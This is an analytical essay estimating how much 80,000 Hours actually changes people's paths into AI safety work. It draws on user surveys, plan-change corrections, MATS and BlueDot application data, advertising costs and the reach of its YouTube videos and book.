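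The results depend heavily on who is surveyed. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% said it had influenced their careers more than any other EA resource, compared with 7% for the Centre for Effective Altruism. As expected, the 61% figure is higher than the share in Coefficient Giving's survey, by a factor of three, because everyone surveyed already used 80,000 Hours and the question compared it only with other EA resources. Coefficient Giving's respondents could name anything in their lives. The EA Survey has a milder version of the same problem because its respondents are already in the movement.

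The 20% is therefore the best available estimate of how often 80,000 Hours was a major influence on people working on catastrophic risks around 2023. It may not apply to the 446 people MATS had taken by early 2026 (20% would be about 90 people), because many of them entered after the period the survey covers and had more ways to hear about AI safety. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks that people now more often encounter AI safety directly than through effective altruism. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours has put far more of its work into AI, so its share among recent MATS fellows could be higher or lower than 20%.

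## Whether they would have entered anyway

A fifth of the respondents to Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named 80,000 Hours among the main influences on their careers. Some of them might be doing the same work today if 80,000 Hours had never existed. A person can sincerely credit a podcast with changing their career even if a friend would have talked them into the same change a few months later.

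The case for 80,000 Hours is strongest for people who weren't looking for AI safety. Maya, the invented physics student, expected to go into climate modelling, and her lecturers were unlikely to tell her about MATS. An early introduction to the field can redirect decades of work, and even someone who would have entered eventually might start two years sooner. If a few people do most of the good in a field, finding one of them could justify an enormous number of page views that had no effect.

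A sceptic could argue that people who listen to long interviews about AI risk tend to be interested in it already. Many have friends in the field or belong to a university group, and could have heard about a fellowship that way. On this view, most of the people 80,000 Hours appears to bring in would have entered anyway.

MATS fellows' plans partly support the sceptics. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report what fellows thought they would have been doing that winter if MATS hadn't existed. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said independent research with one. So more than a third expected to do alignment research even without the fellowship, let alone without whoever told them about it. But 21% thought they would have been at a technology company doing something else, and 13% expected to be taking classes.

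### Plan changes and the 2019 correction

80,000 Hours has tried to measure its effect since its early years. Its basic unit is the plan change, a shift in someone's career plans that the person attributes at least partly to 80,000 Hours. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports that it had collected 107 significant plan changes by December 2013, and includes 27 case studies.

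Simply counting plan changes gives a slight change of mind the same weight as a complete change of career. By 2018, 80,000 Hours was therefore sorting plan changes into buckets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The rating, which could also be negative, depended on how likely the change was to happen without 80,000 Hours and how much more good the person would do as a result. Staff still had to guess what would have happened otherwise, often from what the person told them.

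Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, followed up with some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours, and some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that it had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours says the most important mistake it found out about in 2019 was overestimating its influence on people's career changes. Five plan changes that it had rated at 100 or more failed its new standard. It had overestimated its influence particularly on people who already had ties to the EA community, which often helps people change careers without any involvement from 80,000 Hours.

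I expect most outside checks to lower an organisation's estimate, since people tend to be generous when the organisation that helped them asks how much it helped. Cotra's correction matters more than most because it affected the cases 80,000 Hours considered its best. It still left about half of the claimed impact, which is hard to reconcile with the view that 80,000 Hours makes no difference.

80,000 Hours spent the equivalent of one person's full-time work in 2019 on two replacement systems. In one, staff investigate the most valuable cases, called top plan changes, in depth. The other covers more people and counts a "criteria-based" plan change when someone takes a different job or graduate course and estimates at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reports 188 criteria-based changes for 2020 and a net increase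 of 11 top plan changes, after staff added 12 and removed an old one that no longer qualified.

Koehler explains that 266 of the 2,138 respondents to the 2022 user survey reported a criteria-based plan change. If each of them had exactly the threshold 30% chance of doing something else without 80,000 Hours, then 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. If the average chance were 60%, it would have caused about 160. Staff who read the answers thought 19 cases were the most impressive examples of counterfactual impact and 69 were moderately impressive. The changes spanned different problem areas, so only some will have involved AI safety.

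### Discounted, impact-adjusted peak years

80,000 Hours also began estimating the value of each of its top plan changes in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, or DIPYs. A peak year is a year of work at the height of someone's productivity. The impact adjustment gives more weight to years in jobs that do more good, and the discount gives less weight to years further in the future. A DIPY estimate is supposed to count only the difference 80,000 Hours made.

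This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose Maya will have ten peak years in AI safety, and that a year of that work has a weight of 1 and a year of climate modelling has a weight of 0.2. Moving from climate modelling to AI safety gains 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 adjusted years. If there's a 40% chance that she wouldn't have moved without 80,000 Hours, then 80,000 Hours' expected share is 3.2. Her peak years are a long way off, so we halve this to get 1.6 DIPYs.

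The estimate depends mostly on the guesses. If Maya's friends would probably have persuaded her anyway, the 40% might be 20%, and the total falls to 0.8 DIPYs. With the original 40% but a weight of 0.4 for AI safety, the total is 0.4 DIPYs. With a weight of 0.1, it is slightly negative, because Maya would have done more good in climate modelling.

An engineer who would have moved into AI safety two years later anyway should count for much less than one who would never have moved, since 80,000 Hours added at most two years to his time in the field. He would also have spent those two years learning things that would make him better at the job. 80,000 Hours admits that its older evaluations didn't properly account for this.

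80,000 Hours has many doubts about DIPYs. Koehler says they are very rough and get little weight, because counterfactuals and response rates are hard to estimate accurately. A colleague formerly responsible for impact evaluation listed further problems. The estimates take hundreds of hours and lag by years. Staff often rate the same case differently, and one person's ratings drift over time. In most cases, the organisation's own staff interview the people they helped, which encourages polite answers, although it has sometimes paid a third party for the interviews. 80,000 Hours can't publish the case studies, so outsiders can't check them.

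When Koehler wrote, 80,000 Hours had last done this analysis in 2020, so its most careful attempt to measure the counterfactual predates almost all of MATS and doesn't cover the 2025 decision. 80,000 Hours relies more on figures such as job board clicks and hours of engagement, which it thinks tend to lead to real plan changes. That may well be true, but the sceptics are asking how often that happens.

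### Diminishing returns

80,000 Hours has also found it hard to keep up its early rate of plan changes. Todd thought it had produced fewer in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. His leading explanation was that its audience had grown dramatically from 2015 to 2017, giving it a one-off boost from people who were easy to help and hadn't heard its advice before. In its report for 2022, the organisation guessed that its impact per staff member was still falling but believed it remained cost-effective.

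If Todd is right about 2017, both sides are partly right. 80,000 Hours can make a difference when it reaches people who have never come across these ideas, but once it has reached most of the easy cases, doubling the staff won't double the number of people it redirects. A new audience could produce another boost, and the AI in Context channel may have reached one. But it would be a mistake to assume that staff hired in 2026 will each produce as many plan changes, on average, as staff did in the early years.

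### A stricter test from headhunting

Headhunting gives a cleaner comparison, because an employer usually knows whether it had already heard of a candidate. The 24 known placements from 491 searches are those where 80,000 Hours thinks its work had some counterfactual effect. In 15 cases from 2025, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom it wasn't otherwise considering.

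This is much better evidence than asking people to imagine what they would have done without the podcast. The total is also probably too low, since employers take months to hire and don't always report back. But 80,000 Hours describes the 15 as roles that likely wouldn't have been filled otherwise, which goes further than the evidence, because the employer might have hired its second choice. The test shows that a search changed who got the job, and many of those people may have worked in AI safety already.

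The headhunters' later estimate that one in six eventual hires is on their list also doesn't show how many were hired because of the list, since some people on it would have applied anyway. There was only one known placement for every 20 searches, so employers would perhaps have found a good share of the listed hires themselves, though some searches will also have ended without a hire.

### How many people a course redirected

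The AI alignment course that BlueDot's team ran from EA Cambridge in 2022 is a useful comparison. The team received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 per student. It estimated from CVs and application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for all of them online and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

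That is an increase of 105, but BlueDot doesn't claim to have redirected them all. It divided them according to what they had written when they applied:

| Stated plans on applying | Number | BlueDot's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No interest in an AI safety career, or no career plan | 20 | Mostly redirected by the course |
| Wanted to work in AI safety but hadn't started | 85 | Accelerated by the course |

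About four fifths of the new entrants already wanted to enter. I find this split more convincing than most self-reports, because people stated their plans before the course, when they had no reason to make it look good. But the field was growing quickly, and some of the 20 might have changed their minds after ChatGPT came out even without a course. BlueDot could have learned more by also tracking the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer, though they were probably weaker candidates on average.

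If we accept BlueDot's figures, the whole course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20 people it redirected. The course would be cheap even if it had redirected only 10 people, and this estimate leaves out whatever the 85 gained by starting sooner.

These results measure the effect of the course, not of 80,000 Hours. Some of the 85 may have wanted to work in AI safety because they had read 80,000 Hours, in which case the website changed their plans and the course sped them up. Others may have found the course through 80,000 Hours after deciding to enter the field. The one-in-five share therefore can't be applied to people 80,000 Hours refers, who might be more decided than BlueDot's applicants or much less so.

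### When one applicant takes another's place

If 80,000 Hours persuades someone to apply to MATS who would never have done so otherwise, and they get in, they usually take a place that would have gone to someone else. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, with rates ranging from 2.6% to 33% between mentors. MATS was short of money and mentor time, and it considered the people who narrowly missed out quite talented. Some applicants with perfect scores on its programming test didn't get a place.

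So the value of a referral to a fellowship with a fixed number of places is roughly:

*chance of admission × (value of the person admitted − value of the person displaced)*

"Value" here means how much more good someone does because they have the place. Say the value is 10 units for a good applicant and would have been 8 for the person they displace. At a 15% chance of admission, the referral is worth 0.15 × (10 − 8) = 0.3 units. Ignoring the displaced person would give 1.5 units, which is five times too high. If half of the people 80,000 Hours refers would have applied anyway, the average referral is worth 0.15 units.

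Places have become harder to get since then. According to the unsigned analyses of MATS's selection process, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and MATS took 120, or about 5.5%. MATS had nearly twice as many places as in winter 2023–24 but about five times as many applicants. The fall in the acceptance rate probably exaggerates how much competition has increased, because the first form now takes only an hour or two and may attract more casual applicants. A good applicant's chance will also be higher than the average, but I use the average below for simplicity.

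| Invented applicant | Chance of admission | Value if admitted | Value of person displaced | Value of referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, winter 2023–24 | 15% | 10 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Good, summer 2026 | 5.5% | 10 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Exceptional, summer 2026 | 50% | 100 | 8 | 46 |

The last row is the best argument for continuing to refer people to MATS. In this example, one exceptional applicant is worth about 400 good ones, and MATS believes that most of its impact comes from a few of its most promising applicants. If so, 80,000 Hours would do better to look for a few outstanding people, as its advisers have begun to do, than to send another thousand readers to the application form. It should still worry that outstanding people may be the most likely to have heard about MATS from someone else.

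Displacement is rarely complete, because the person who loses a place at MATS might get one at LASR Labs or ERA, or might do research alone. If they take a place elsewhere, they displace another applicant, and somebody further along the chain may give up on the field. A larger pool of applicants could in principle persuade funders to pay for more places, but in 2023–24 MATS said its funding depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors.

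The argument also applies much less to courses. BlueDot can add discussion groups more easily than MATS can find researchers with spare time, especially now that BlueDot has automated most of the administration. One more good student on a BlueDot course therefore probably displaces, on average, only a fraction of another student.

The fellowship itself may still make a real difference to those who get in. MATS surveyed its early alumni, and 46% responded. Of those, 78% said one of their publications possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. One said that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wouldn't exist without it. But an applicant they displaced might have published something too, and we can't learn what from the survey.

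### Whether 80,000 Hours also supplies mentors

A defender of 80,000 Hours could reply that it has helped to produce mentors as well as applicants. More mentors should mean more places, so applicants would displace each other less. 80,000 Hours has published the stories of Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez as plan changes, and both researchers have been involved in MATS.

Nanda's contribution is easy to see. For winter 2023–24 he trained 30 people remotely for a month and then accepted 10 of them, about a sixth of the whole cohort. The other 20 got some training from him without getting a place.

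It is less clear how much of this 80,000 Hours can take credit for. Nanda already knew about AI safety before his advising call, though the call helped him to act. If there was a 10% chance that he would never have become a mentor without it, 80,000 Hours could take credit for one of his ten places in expectation, which would still be an excellent result for a single call.

Even this may be too generous for that winter. MATS couldn't afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, so it divided a limited number of places among them. Without Nanda, it could have given his ten places to other mentors, so the cohort needn't have been smaller. The fellows would have lost his supervision, though, which may have been much better than the alternative. The reply is stronger over several years, because good mentors help MATS raise money.

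At Perez's suggestion, MATS paid a company called CodeSignal to test applicants' programming. Of the applicants MATS accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of all those tested. Helping mentors pick better fellows makes each place more valuable, even if the number of places stays the same. But 80,000 Hours' listing of Perez as a plan change only implies that it had some influence on him, and Cotra's follow-up is a good reason not to assume that this influence was decisive.

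So the reply works in principle, and a single mentor could outweigh many ordinary referrals. But two success stories that 80,000 Hours selected can't show how often this happens. Mentoring also takes time from research. About three quarters of the mentors who answered MATS's survey would otherwise have spent the time on their existing projects.

### The price of replacing a referral

If 80,000 Hours stopped sending people to BlueDot, BlueDot could advertise for replacements. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that each application from a LinkedIn advertisement cost £75.83. BlueDot accepted about one in three of these, so each accepted applicant cost £227.59, compared with £345.30 on Twitter. Reddit had the cheapest clicks, at 17p, but none led to an accepted application.

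At the LinkedIn price, replacing 50 accepted applicants from 80,000 Hours would have cost BlueDot about £11,400. That is little compared with 80,000 Hours' 2024 budget of $10.4 million, which also pays for much else. Referrals from 80,000 Hours are free for BlueDot, but 80,000 Hours pays for the articles and staff that produce them. 80,000 Hours also spent $4.8 million on advertising and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years.

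The £227.59 is a 2024 price from a small campaign. I doubt it would stay that low for thousands of people, since advertisers tend to reach the most receptive people first. BlueDot has since rewritten its advertisements and tried other platforms, which could have lowered the price.

Accepted applicants aren't all equally useful. Half of the participants on the June 2024 course submitted a project. Jones thought the course was only okay at motivating people, some of whom failed to grasp why catastrophic risks mattered. Someone who has already listened to 20 hours of the 80,000 Hours Podcast may understand this. BlueDot could find out whether listeners do better by comparing the share of listeners and of other participants who finish the course and later enter the field.

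### The cost to people who don't get in

Referrals also take up the time of people who follow them and are rejected. In summer 2026, MATS turned down about 2,080 applicants. If each spent one to two hours on the first form, together they spent one to two working years, not counting time spent on later stages. One successful applicant for the autumn cohort estimated spending 35 to 40 hours in total, mostly on written answers for nine research streams, eight of which turned the applicant down.

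MATS says past applicants and fellows often found its selection problems fun and useful for building skills. I'm sure some did, but people who hated the process are less likely to have stayed in touch.

The discouragement can continue after the application is finished. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a job seeker describes starting to move into AI safety in March 2025 and spending about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships. They came to feel they were practising looking competent instead of becoming competent. They now advise people with enough savings to offer specific help to existing projects. Several commenters pointed out that many people don't have those savings, and one had seen people pressured into quitting jobs or degrees when their families couldn't afford it.

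Another commenter wanted the field to be honest about job prospects. Recruiters tell students that AI safety needs them because so few people work on it, and then the students' applications keep getting rejected. 80,000 Hours makes much the same appeal. If the field lacks experienced researchers and managers, it can be short of people and still have no room for most applicants. A student who has just read a problem profile could easily miss this.

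80,000 Hours has looked for harm of this sort. In its 2022 survey, 26 respondents, or about 1%, said the organisation had reduced their impact. Koehler says the common themes were demoralisation and careers that were a poor fit. She warns against taking the survey at face value because of who chooses to answer. Someone who gave up after repeated rejections has little reason to answer a survey from the organisation that encouraged them.

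Even a small harm from rejection matters when most applicants are rejected. In the summer 2026 example, referring a good applicant was worth 0.11 units. If a rejection does 0.05 units of harm through lost time and confidence, and 94.5% of applicants are rejected, the expected harm is about 0.047 units, which removes more than 40% of the benefit. At 0.12 units of harm per rejection, the referral does slightly more harm than good. 80,000 Hours could help by listing recent acceptance rates with each fellowship, so that people can judge whether applying is worth their time.

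## How far 80,000 Hours reaches beyond effective altruism

80,000 Hours probably makes more difference when it reaches people outside effective altruism, because they are less likely than members to hear about AI safety elsewhere. It's hard to establish how many of them it reaches, partly because "outside" can mean several things.

If Maya, the invented physics student, had never heard of EA when she played her first podcast episode, then 80,000 Hours reached an outsider. If she then joins an EA group and goes to its conferences, 80,000 Hours has also recruited her to the movement, but if she joins only an AI safety group, it has brought someone into the field who never became part of EA. Maya may also be unusual, because even if most of the audience are outsiders, most of those who win fellowships could come from the minority who were already in EA.

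### Newcomers and recruits

The best reason to think 80,000 Hours reaches newcomers is that almost everyone has to choose a career, while few people go looking for a philosophy of doing good. A student who knows nothing about EA can find its website by searching for jobs that help people. Critics of the 2025 decision made much the same point when they worried about losing a broad entry point.

But people who find 80,000 Hours from outside EA may later join the movement. 80,000 Hours ranks problems the way EA does, and for years it gave new subscribers a free book. According to a post on the EA Forum, they could choose *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to EA; *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk; or 80,000 Hours' own guide. In a 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours calls itself the largest single source of new people in the EA community. If most people enter AI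 safety through EA, the field will tend to share the movement's assumptions and social ties, and may miss people who dislike EA.

These views are compatible, since anyone who first hears of EA from 80,000 Hours was outside the movement until then. They differ on how many newcomers join and whether the rest ever do anything about AI.

### What members of the movement say

In the 2024 EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism, about 59% said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, more than chose any other factor. According to 80,000 Hours, 34% also named it among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections.

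The survey also asked where people first heard of EA, and 15.8% chose 80,000 Hours. This is a better measure of how well 80,000 Hours reaches outsiders, because someone can hear of EA from a friend and only later find 80,000 Hours useful. Personal contacts were the most common answer, at 17.9%, so the "largest single source" claim is true only on the looser measure.

Both figures are probably a little high, because 18.5% of respondents had come to the survey through 80,000 Hours. Leaving them out gives lower results:

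| Answer in the 2024 EA Survey | All respondents | Without those who came through 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA from 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved | 59.2% | 53.2% |

The adjustment may go too far, since people who discovered EA through 80,000 Hours are also more likely to see its survey links. Some respondents who chose "personal contact" also said that contact had sent them to 80,000 Hours. Either way, 80,000 Hours remains one of EA's main recruiters.

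80,000 Hours also brings in people less like EA's existing members. Among respondents who weren't White, 22.4% first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours, compared with 13.4% of White respondents. The figures were 19.5% for women and 14.3% for men. Less engaged respondents were somewhat more likely than highly engaged ones to have found EA this way, perhaps because reading a website requires less commitment than joining a group.

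The share of people who credit 80,000 Hours with introducing them to EA has grown from between 3% and 5% in 2014 and 2015, but it seems to have stopped growing among the newest members. In the 2018 survey, it was about a quarter among people who had discovered EA that year, and in 2024 it was 24.6% among the most recent group. The comparison is rough because the groups aren't defined identically. The newsletter's audience more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, so one might have expected the share to rise. Other sources may have grown just as fast, or the newer readers may be less inclined to join.

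The EA Survey can't show how many people 80,000 Hours reaches outside effective altruism, because it leaves out readers who never joined the movement. If 1,000 members found EA through the website, the survey results would be the same whether the website had 10,000 new readers, of whom 9,000 never joined, or a million, of whom 999,000 never joined.

Probably only a tiny proportion of 80,000 Hours' readers join effective altruism (EA). The American publisher of Todd's *80,000 Hours* says the organisation reaches four million readers a year. If 10,000 of them joined EA every year, which seems generous, that would be one in 400. The rest include people who left after a few seconds and people who quietly changed careers, and it would be useful to know how many of each there are.

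### Surveys of users and of the public

80,000 Hours' survey of its own users is more helpful here because it includes people who never joined the effective altruism movement. In 2022, 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they encountered 80,000 Hours. Roughly four in ten were therefore new to it, or at least didn't remember hearing of it.

The real share of newcomers is probably higher. 80,000 Hours promoted the survey in its newsletter and podcast, on the EA Forum, in EA Facebook groups and to Reddit audiences close to the movement. It also wrote individually to people it had advised and to those whose plans it had changed. Casual readers, such as someone who had read two articles about becoming a doctor, were unlikely to hear about the survey and even less likely to finish it.

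Only 4% of respondents had no engagement with EA, but engagement didn't require joining the movement. Spending about five hours on 80,000 Hours' website counted as mild engagement, subscribing to its podcast as moderate, and applying for careers advice as considerable. Someone could reach the third level without meeting anyone from the movement or agreeing with it. The 15% who described themselves as highly engaged are a more meaningful figure, because that level meant heavy involvement in the community, such as helping to lead a group or working at an EA organisation.

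80,000 Hours' *Coaching Applications Analysis* suggests that the organisation has long had many users from outside effective altruism (EA). It covers 91 people who applied for coaching between October 2013 and January 2014. From the applications, staff judged that about half were unfamiliar with EA, a quarter somewhat familiar and a quarter very familiar.

Surprisingly, many applicants found the service through EA's own networks without knowing much about EA. Of the 80 answers about how applicants had found it, 20 named one of 80,000 Hours' student groups, almost all at Oxford or Cambridge, and 11 named somebody the staff knew to be familiar with EA. Another five named LessWrong or the Center for Applied Rationality, which were closely tied to the movement, and 13 named Google. Counting these channels alone would have made the audience look more insular than it was.

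Staff noticed two loose clusters of people. "Rationalists" tended to work in technology, science or business. "Globalists" had often worked in several countries, leaned towards law, nonprofits or the humanities, and knew very little about EA. The analysis suggested that 80,000 Hours either focus on one cluster or experiment more with the globalists. The later emphasis on AI safety research probably suited the rationalists better, although an international lawyer could now be valuable in AI governance.

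The two sources measured newcomers differently, so their figures of half in 2014 and 39% in 2022 don't show that the share fell. In 2014, staff guessed from written applications how familiar applicants were with EA. The 2022 respondents reported whether they had heard of EA at all, and someone can have heard of it and still be unfamiliar with it.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and estimated that around 1% knew of 80,000 Hours. To check their answers, it asked people who said they recognised the name to pick out what 80,000 Hours does. Rethink Priorities' earlier American poll, *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, put the figure at 1.3% without this check.

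The check matters because some people say they have heard of things that don't exist. In the 2025 survey, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When respondents had to explain what EA meant, the estimate fell to between 1% and 2%.

80,000 Hours is nearly as well known in the United States as effective altruism (EA), but both are obscure. Still, one percent of American adults is more than two million people. The published results don't show how many people who had heard of 80,000 Hours had also heard of EA. Rethink Priorities could probably find out from the survey answers it already has, which would provide the most direct evidence yet on whether 80,000 Hours has an audience outside EA.

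Its association with EA probably doesn't put off many people who haven't heard of EA. When researchers described EA to such people, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Among people who already knew about EA, between 20% and 28% felt negative, and those aware of FTX rated it lower. The association may therefore hurt 80,000 Hours more with the well-informed professionals it increasingly wants to reach than with students who have never heard of EA.

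### Paid advertising and the newsletter

80,000 Hours began its marketing programme in 2022, and most of the $4.8 million it spent on advertising from 2023 to mid-2025 coincided with rapid growth in the newsletter, as figures from 80,000 Hours show:

| Year | Subscribers at the end of the year | Books given away |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 170,725 | No figure |
| 2022 | 279,037 | 45,026 |
| 2023 | 428,532 | 45,459 |
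| 2024 | 562,535 | 32,312 |

The list is too long to consist mostly of committed members of EA. But 80,000 Hours explained on the EA Forum that it targeted most of its early advertisements fairly narrowly at students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities, because its advice had been most useful to them. Rethink Priorities found that people who had attended elite American universities were more likely than other university attendees to know about EA. The advertisements could reach thousands of people who had never heard of EA but closely resembled its members.

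In the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours identified a high cost per promising user, which is compatible with rapid growth in subscribers. It spent about $3 million on marketing in 2024 and gained 134,003 subscribers, or roughly $22 for each one, though the money also bought other things and some new subscribers only replaced people who had left. If one subscriber in 100 were promising, each promising person would cost about $2,200, but if only one in 1,000 were, each would cost about $22,000 for the same number of sign-ups.

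BlueDot's LinkedIn advertising costs about £228 (roughly $290) per accepted applicant. For 80,000 Hours to match that price on BlueDot places alone, about one in 13 new subscribers would have to win a place on a course, which seems very unlikely for a general careers newsletter. The comparison is harsh, since a subscriber might instead apply for a job, recommend the newsletter to a friend, or take a course five years later. But it suggests that buying subscribers is an expensive way to fill courses.

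80,000 Hours didn't say in its review how staff judged who was promising. If staff gave people credit for already knowing about AI safety, they would have undervalued the outsiders that advertising is best at finding. The disappointing result is more worrying if staff looked at what users went on to do.

80,000 Hours planned to cut marketing to about $1 million a year and rely more on content that people find or share without paid promotion. Its newsletter grew more slowly in 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributed mainly to reduced spending. This suggests that much of the newsletter's earlier growth depended on paid promotion.

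The cut was smaller or shorter than planned. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours was advertising for a marketer and wanted to expand quickly. It gave the team's yearly budget as around $2 million, which still covered digital advertisements and sponsorships of large YouTube channels such as Kurzgesagt and Veritasium. The new book may explain some of this spending. The job also includes checking the platforms' reported results against what people do afterwards, a sensible lesson from 2025.

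### Eleven million views on YouTube

AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' separately branded YouTube channel, has reached far more people unfamiliar with the organisation than the newsletter has. Its first video dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast and humanity may lose control of it. In the comments on the launch announcement, 80,000 Hours said it chose the subject because it wanted a compelling story that people would have reason to watch even if they didn't know or trust the organisation. One commenter suspected the opposite, that a detailed set of predictions requires more trust from viewers than an abstract argument does.

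The story attracted attention. Chana Messinger, who runs the video team, published the results on the EA Forum in December 2025. The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. The second video is about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler".

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
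| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

80,000 Hours promoted the first video by emailing 500,000 newsletter subscribers. But the share of people who clicked on it rose as YouTube began recommending it more widely, so its appeal wasn't limited to existing fans. Complaints in the comments also suggest the audience included people who don't usually listen to AI safety researchers. Some viewers called the video alarmist, and others said language models were only "prediction tools" that could never become superintelligent.

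Messinger thinks viewers are less likely than website readers to have found 80,000 Hours some other way, but also less likely to be suited to its advice and probably less engaged. She estimates that an hour of watching could be worth from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the website. At a third, the AI 2027 video would be worth about 467,000 hours of reading, three times the total time spent reading the website in 2024. At a three-hundredth, it would be worth about 4,700 hours, or 3% of that year's total.

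Even at the bottom of this range, the video would cost about $33 per equivalent hour of reading, which Messinger considers cheap compared with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile. On the same assumption, the second video would cost about $117 per hour. These calculations treat reading as the goal. If only people already interested in AI safety go on to act, an extra million hours from everyone else could have very little effect on applications.

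There is no good evidence yet that viewers apply for anything. Messinger says the team lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change their behaviour. The team wants viewers to act on what they learn but hasn't decided how. A commenter who evaluated animal charities noted that millions of people can admire a film and then carry on as before, and asked what the team was trying to achieve. Messinger agreed and said finding a measure of success was the team's biggest open question.

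Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to compare AI safety videos more systematically by multiplying viewing time by ratings for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits the aim. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* welcomes the ratings but argues that viewing time is the wrong starting point if the goal is to get people to act. This objection is hard for a careers organisation to answer, because a ten-minute video that persuades 50 people to apply to BlueDot may be more valuable than a half-hour film that impresses a million.

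80,000 Hours could learn a lot with little effort by linking to one course under a video and asking everyone who applies through the link whether they had heard of EA. This would miss people who apply months later, but even a rough count would be better than a range whose ends differ by a factor of 100.

### People who care about AI first, and Chinese students

After the 2025 decision, the marketing team also began experimenting with what it calls "AI-first" audiences, people who come to 80,000 Hours because of AI rather than a general wish to do good. This could be an important change, because an engineer alarmed by the latest models doesn't need to weigh AI against causes such as malaria, and may have little interest in a movement that makes such comparisons. But, as with the 2025 decision itself, these may be people who would have found the courses anyway.

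The marketing team also planned to reach more Chinese students in English-speaking countries. EA's existing networks could easily miss these students too, and many of them study technical subjects. They would have fewer options than the average reader because most US federal jobs require citizenship, so research fellowships might suit them better than the policy programmes that 80,000 Hours strongly recommends. 80,000 Hours mentions both efforts in its 2025 review but gives no results for either.

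### The book and its reviewers

The new edition of the career guide came out in late May 2026. Earlier editions mostly reached people who had already found 80,000 Hours, but this one is sold in ordinary bookshops. On its *80,000 Hours* page, Penguin calls the book an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller and advertises it as a guide to "a fulfilling, AI-proof career".

That is a clever way to reach outsiders, since far more people worry about AI taking their job than about AI causing a catastrophe. But many buyers will want a secure career, which the AI safety field can't give them. They might read the chapter on AI risk with interest and still choose to become, for example, electricians. A fellowship becomes relevant only if the two chapters on AI turn readers' worry about their own prospects into a worry about everyone's.

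Reviewers outside EA have liked Todd's careers book. Hindustan Times' *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z* compares it with two other new ones and calls it "the most original and helpful of the three". The other two encourage readers to follow their passions, and the reviewer thinks their successful authors overlook the people for whom this didn't work. The Hoover Institution's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026) is a conversation about careers that also introduces listeners to some questions popular in EA, as the economist Russ Roberts and Todd argue about whether Jeff Bezos has lived a worthy life and why most people won't give away 10% of their income.

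Other publicity reached readers much closer to the movement. Marginal Revolution's *80,000 Hours* (2026) praises the book for its serious quantitative approach to careers. This economics blog was among those named most often by the few respondents to the 2024 EA Survey who had discovered the movement through a blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 435* told readers they could still preorder the book and described 80,000 Hours as an effective altruist organisation. In the same survey, 8.4% of respondents had first heard of EA from Astral Codex Ten. A copy sold to one of its regular readers probably doesn't extend 80,000 Hours' reach much.

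Favourable reviews and a place on the bestseller list show that the book can attract general readers. It's too early to know what those readers will do, because someone who bought the book in June 2026 and began with a BlueDot course might not start a fellowship until well into 2027.

### From a wide audience to a fellowship

A broad audience can still produce a narrow group of fellows. Suppose that 80,000 of 100,000 readers are outside EA, and that one in 1,000 of them applies for a fellowship. The other 20,000 are in EA, know people who have done fellowships, and apply at a rate of one in 100. There would be 80 applicants from outside and 200 from inside, so 71% of applicants would come from a fifth of the audience. (These numbers are invented.)

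Reaching more outsiders would only slowly change the share of applicants who come from EA. If 80,000 Hours doubled its outside readers to 160,000 and they applied at the same rate, it would get 80 more applicants, and more than half of the total would still come from EA. It could get the same increase by doubling the application rate among the original 80,000 outsiders, perhaps by introducing them to people in the field. This is one reason to think advising calls matter more for newcomers than for EA members, who have other people to ask.

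Selection could widen the gap further or narrow it. An outsider with a strong doctorate may do well at MATS, but an applicant who has spent two years in an AI safety group will find it easier to explain which research matters and why. 80,000 Hours counts MATS and Horizon fellows among its job board placements but doesn't give their backgrounds. It could also ask each of them whether they had heard of effective altruism when they first came across 80,000 Hours.
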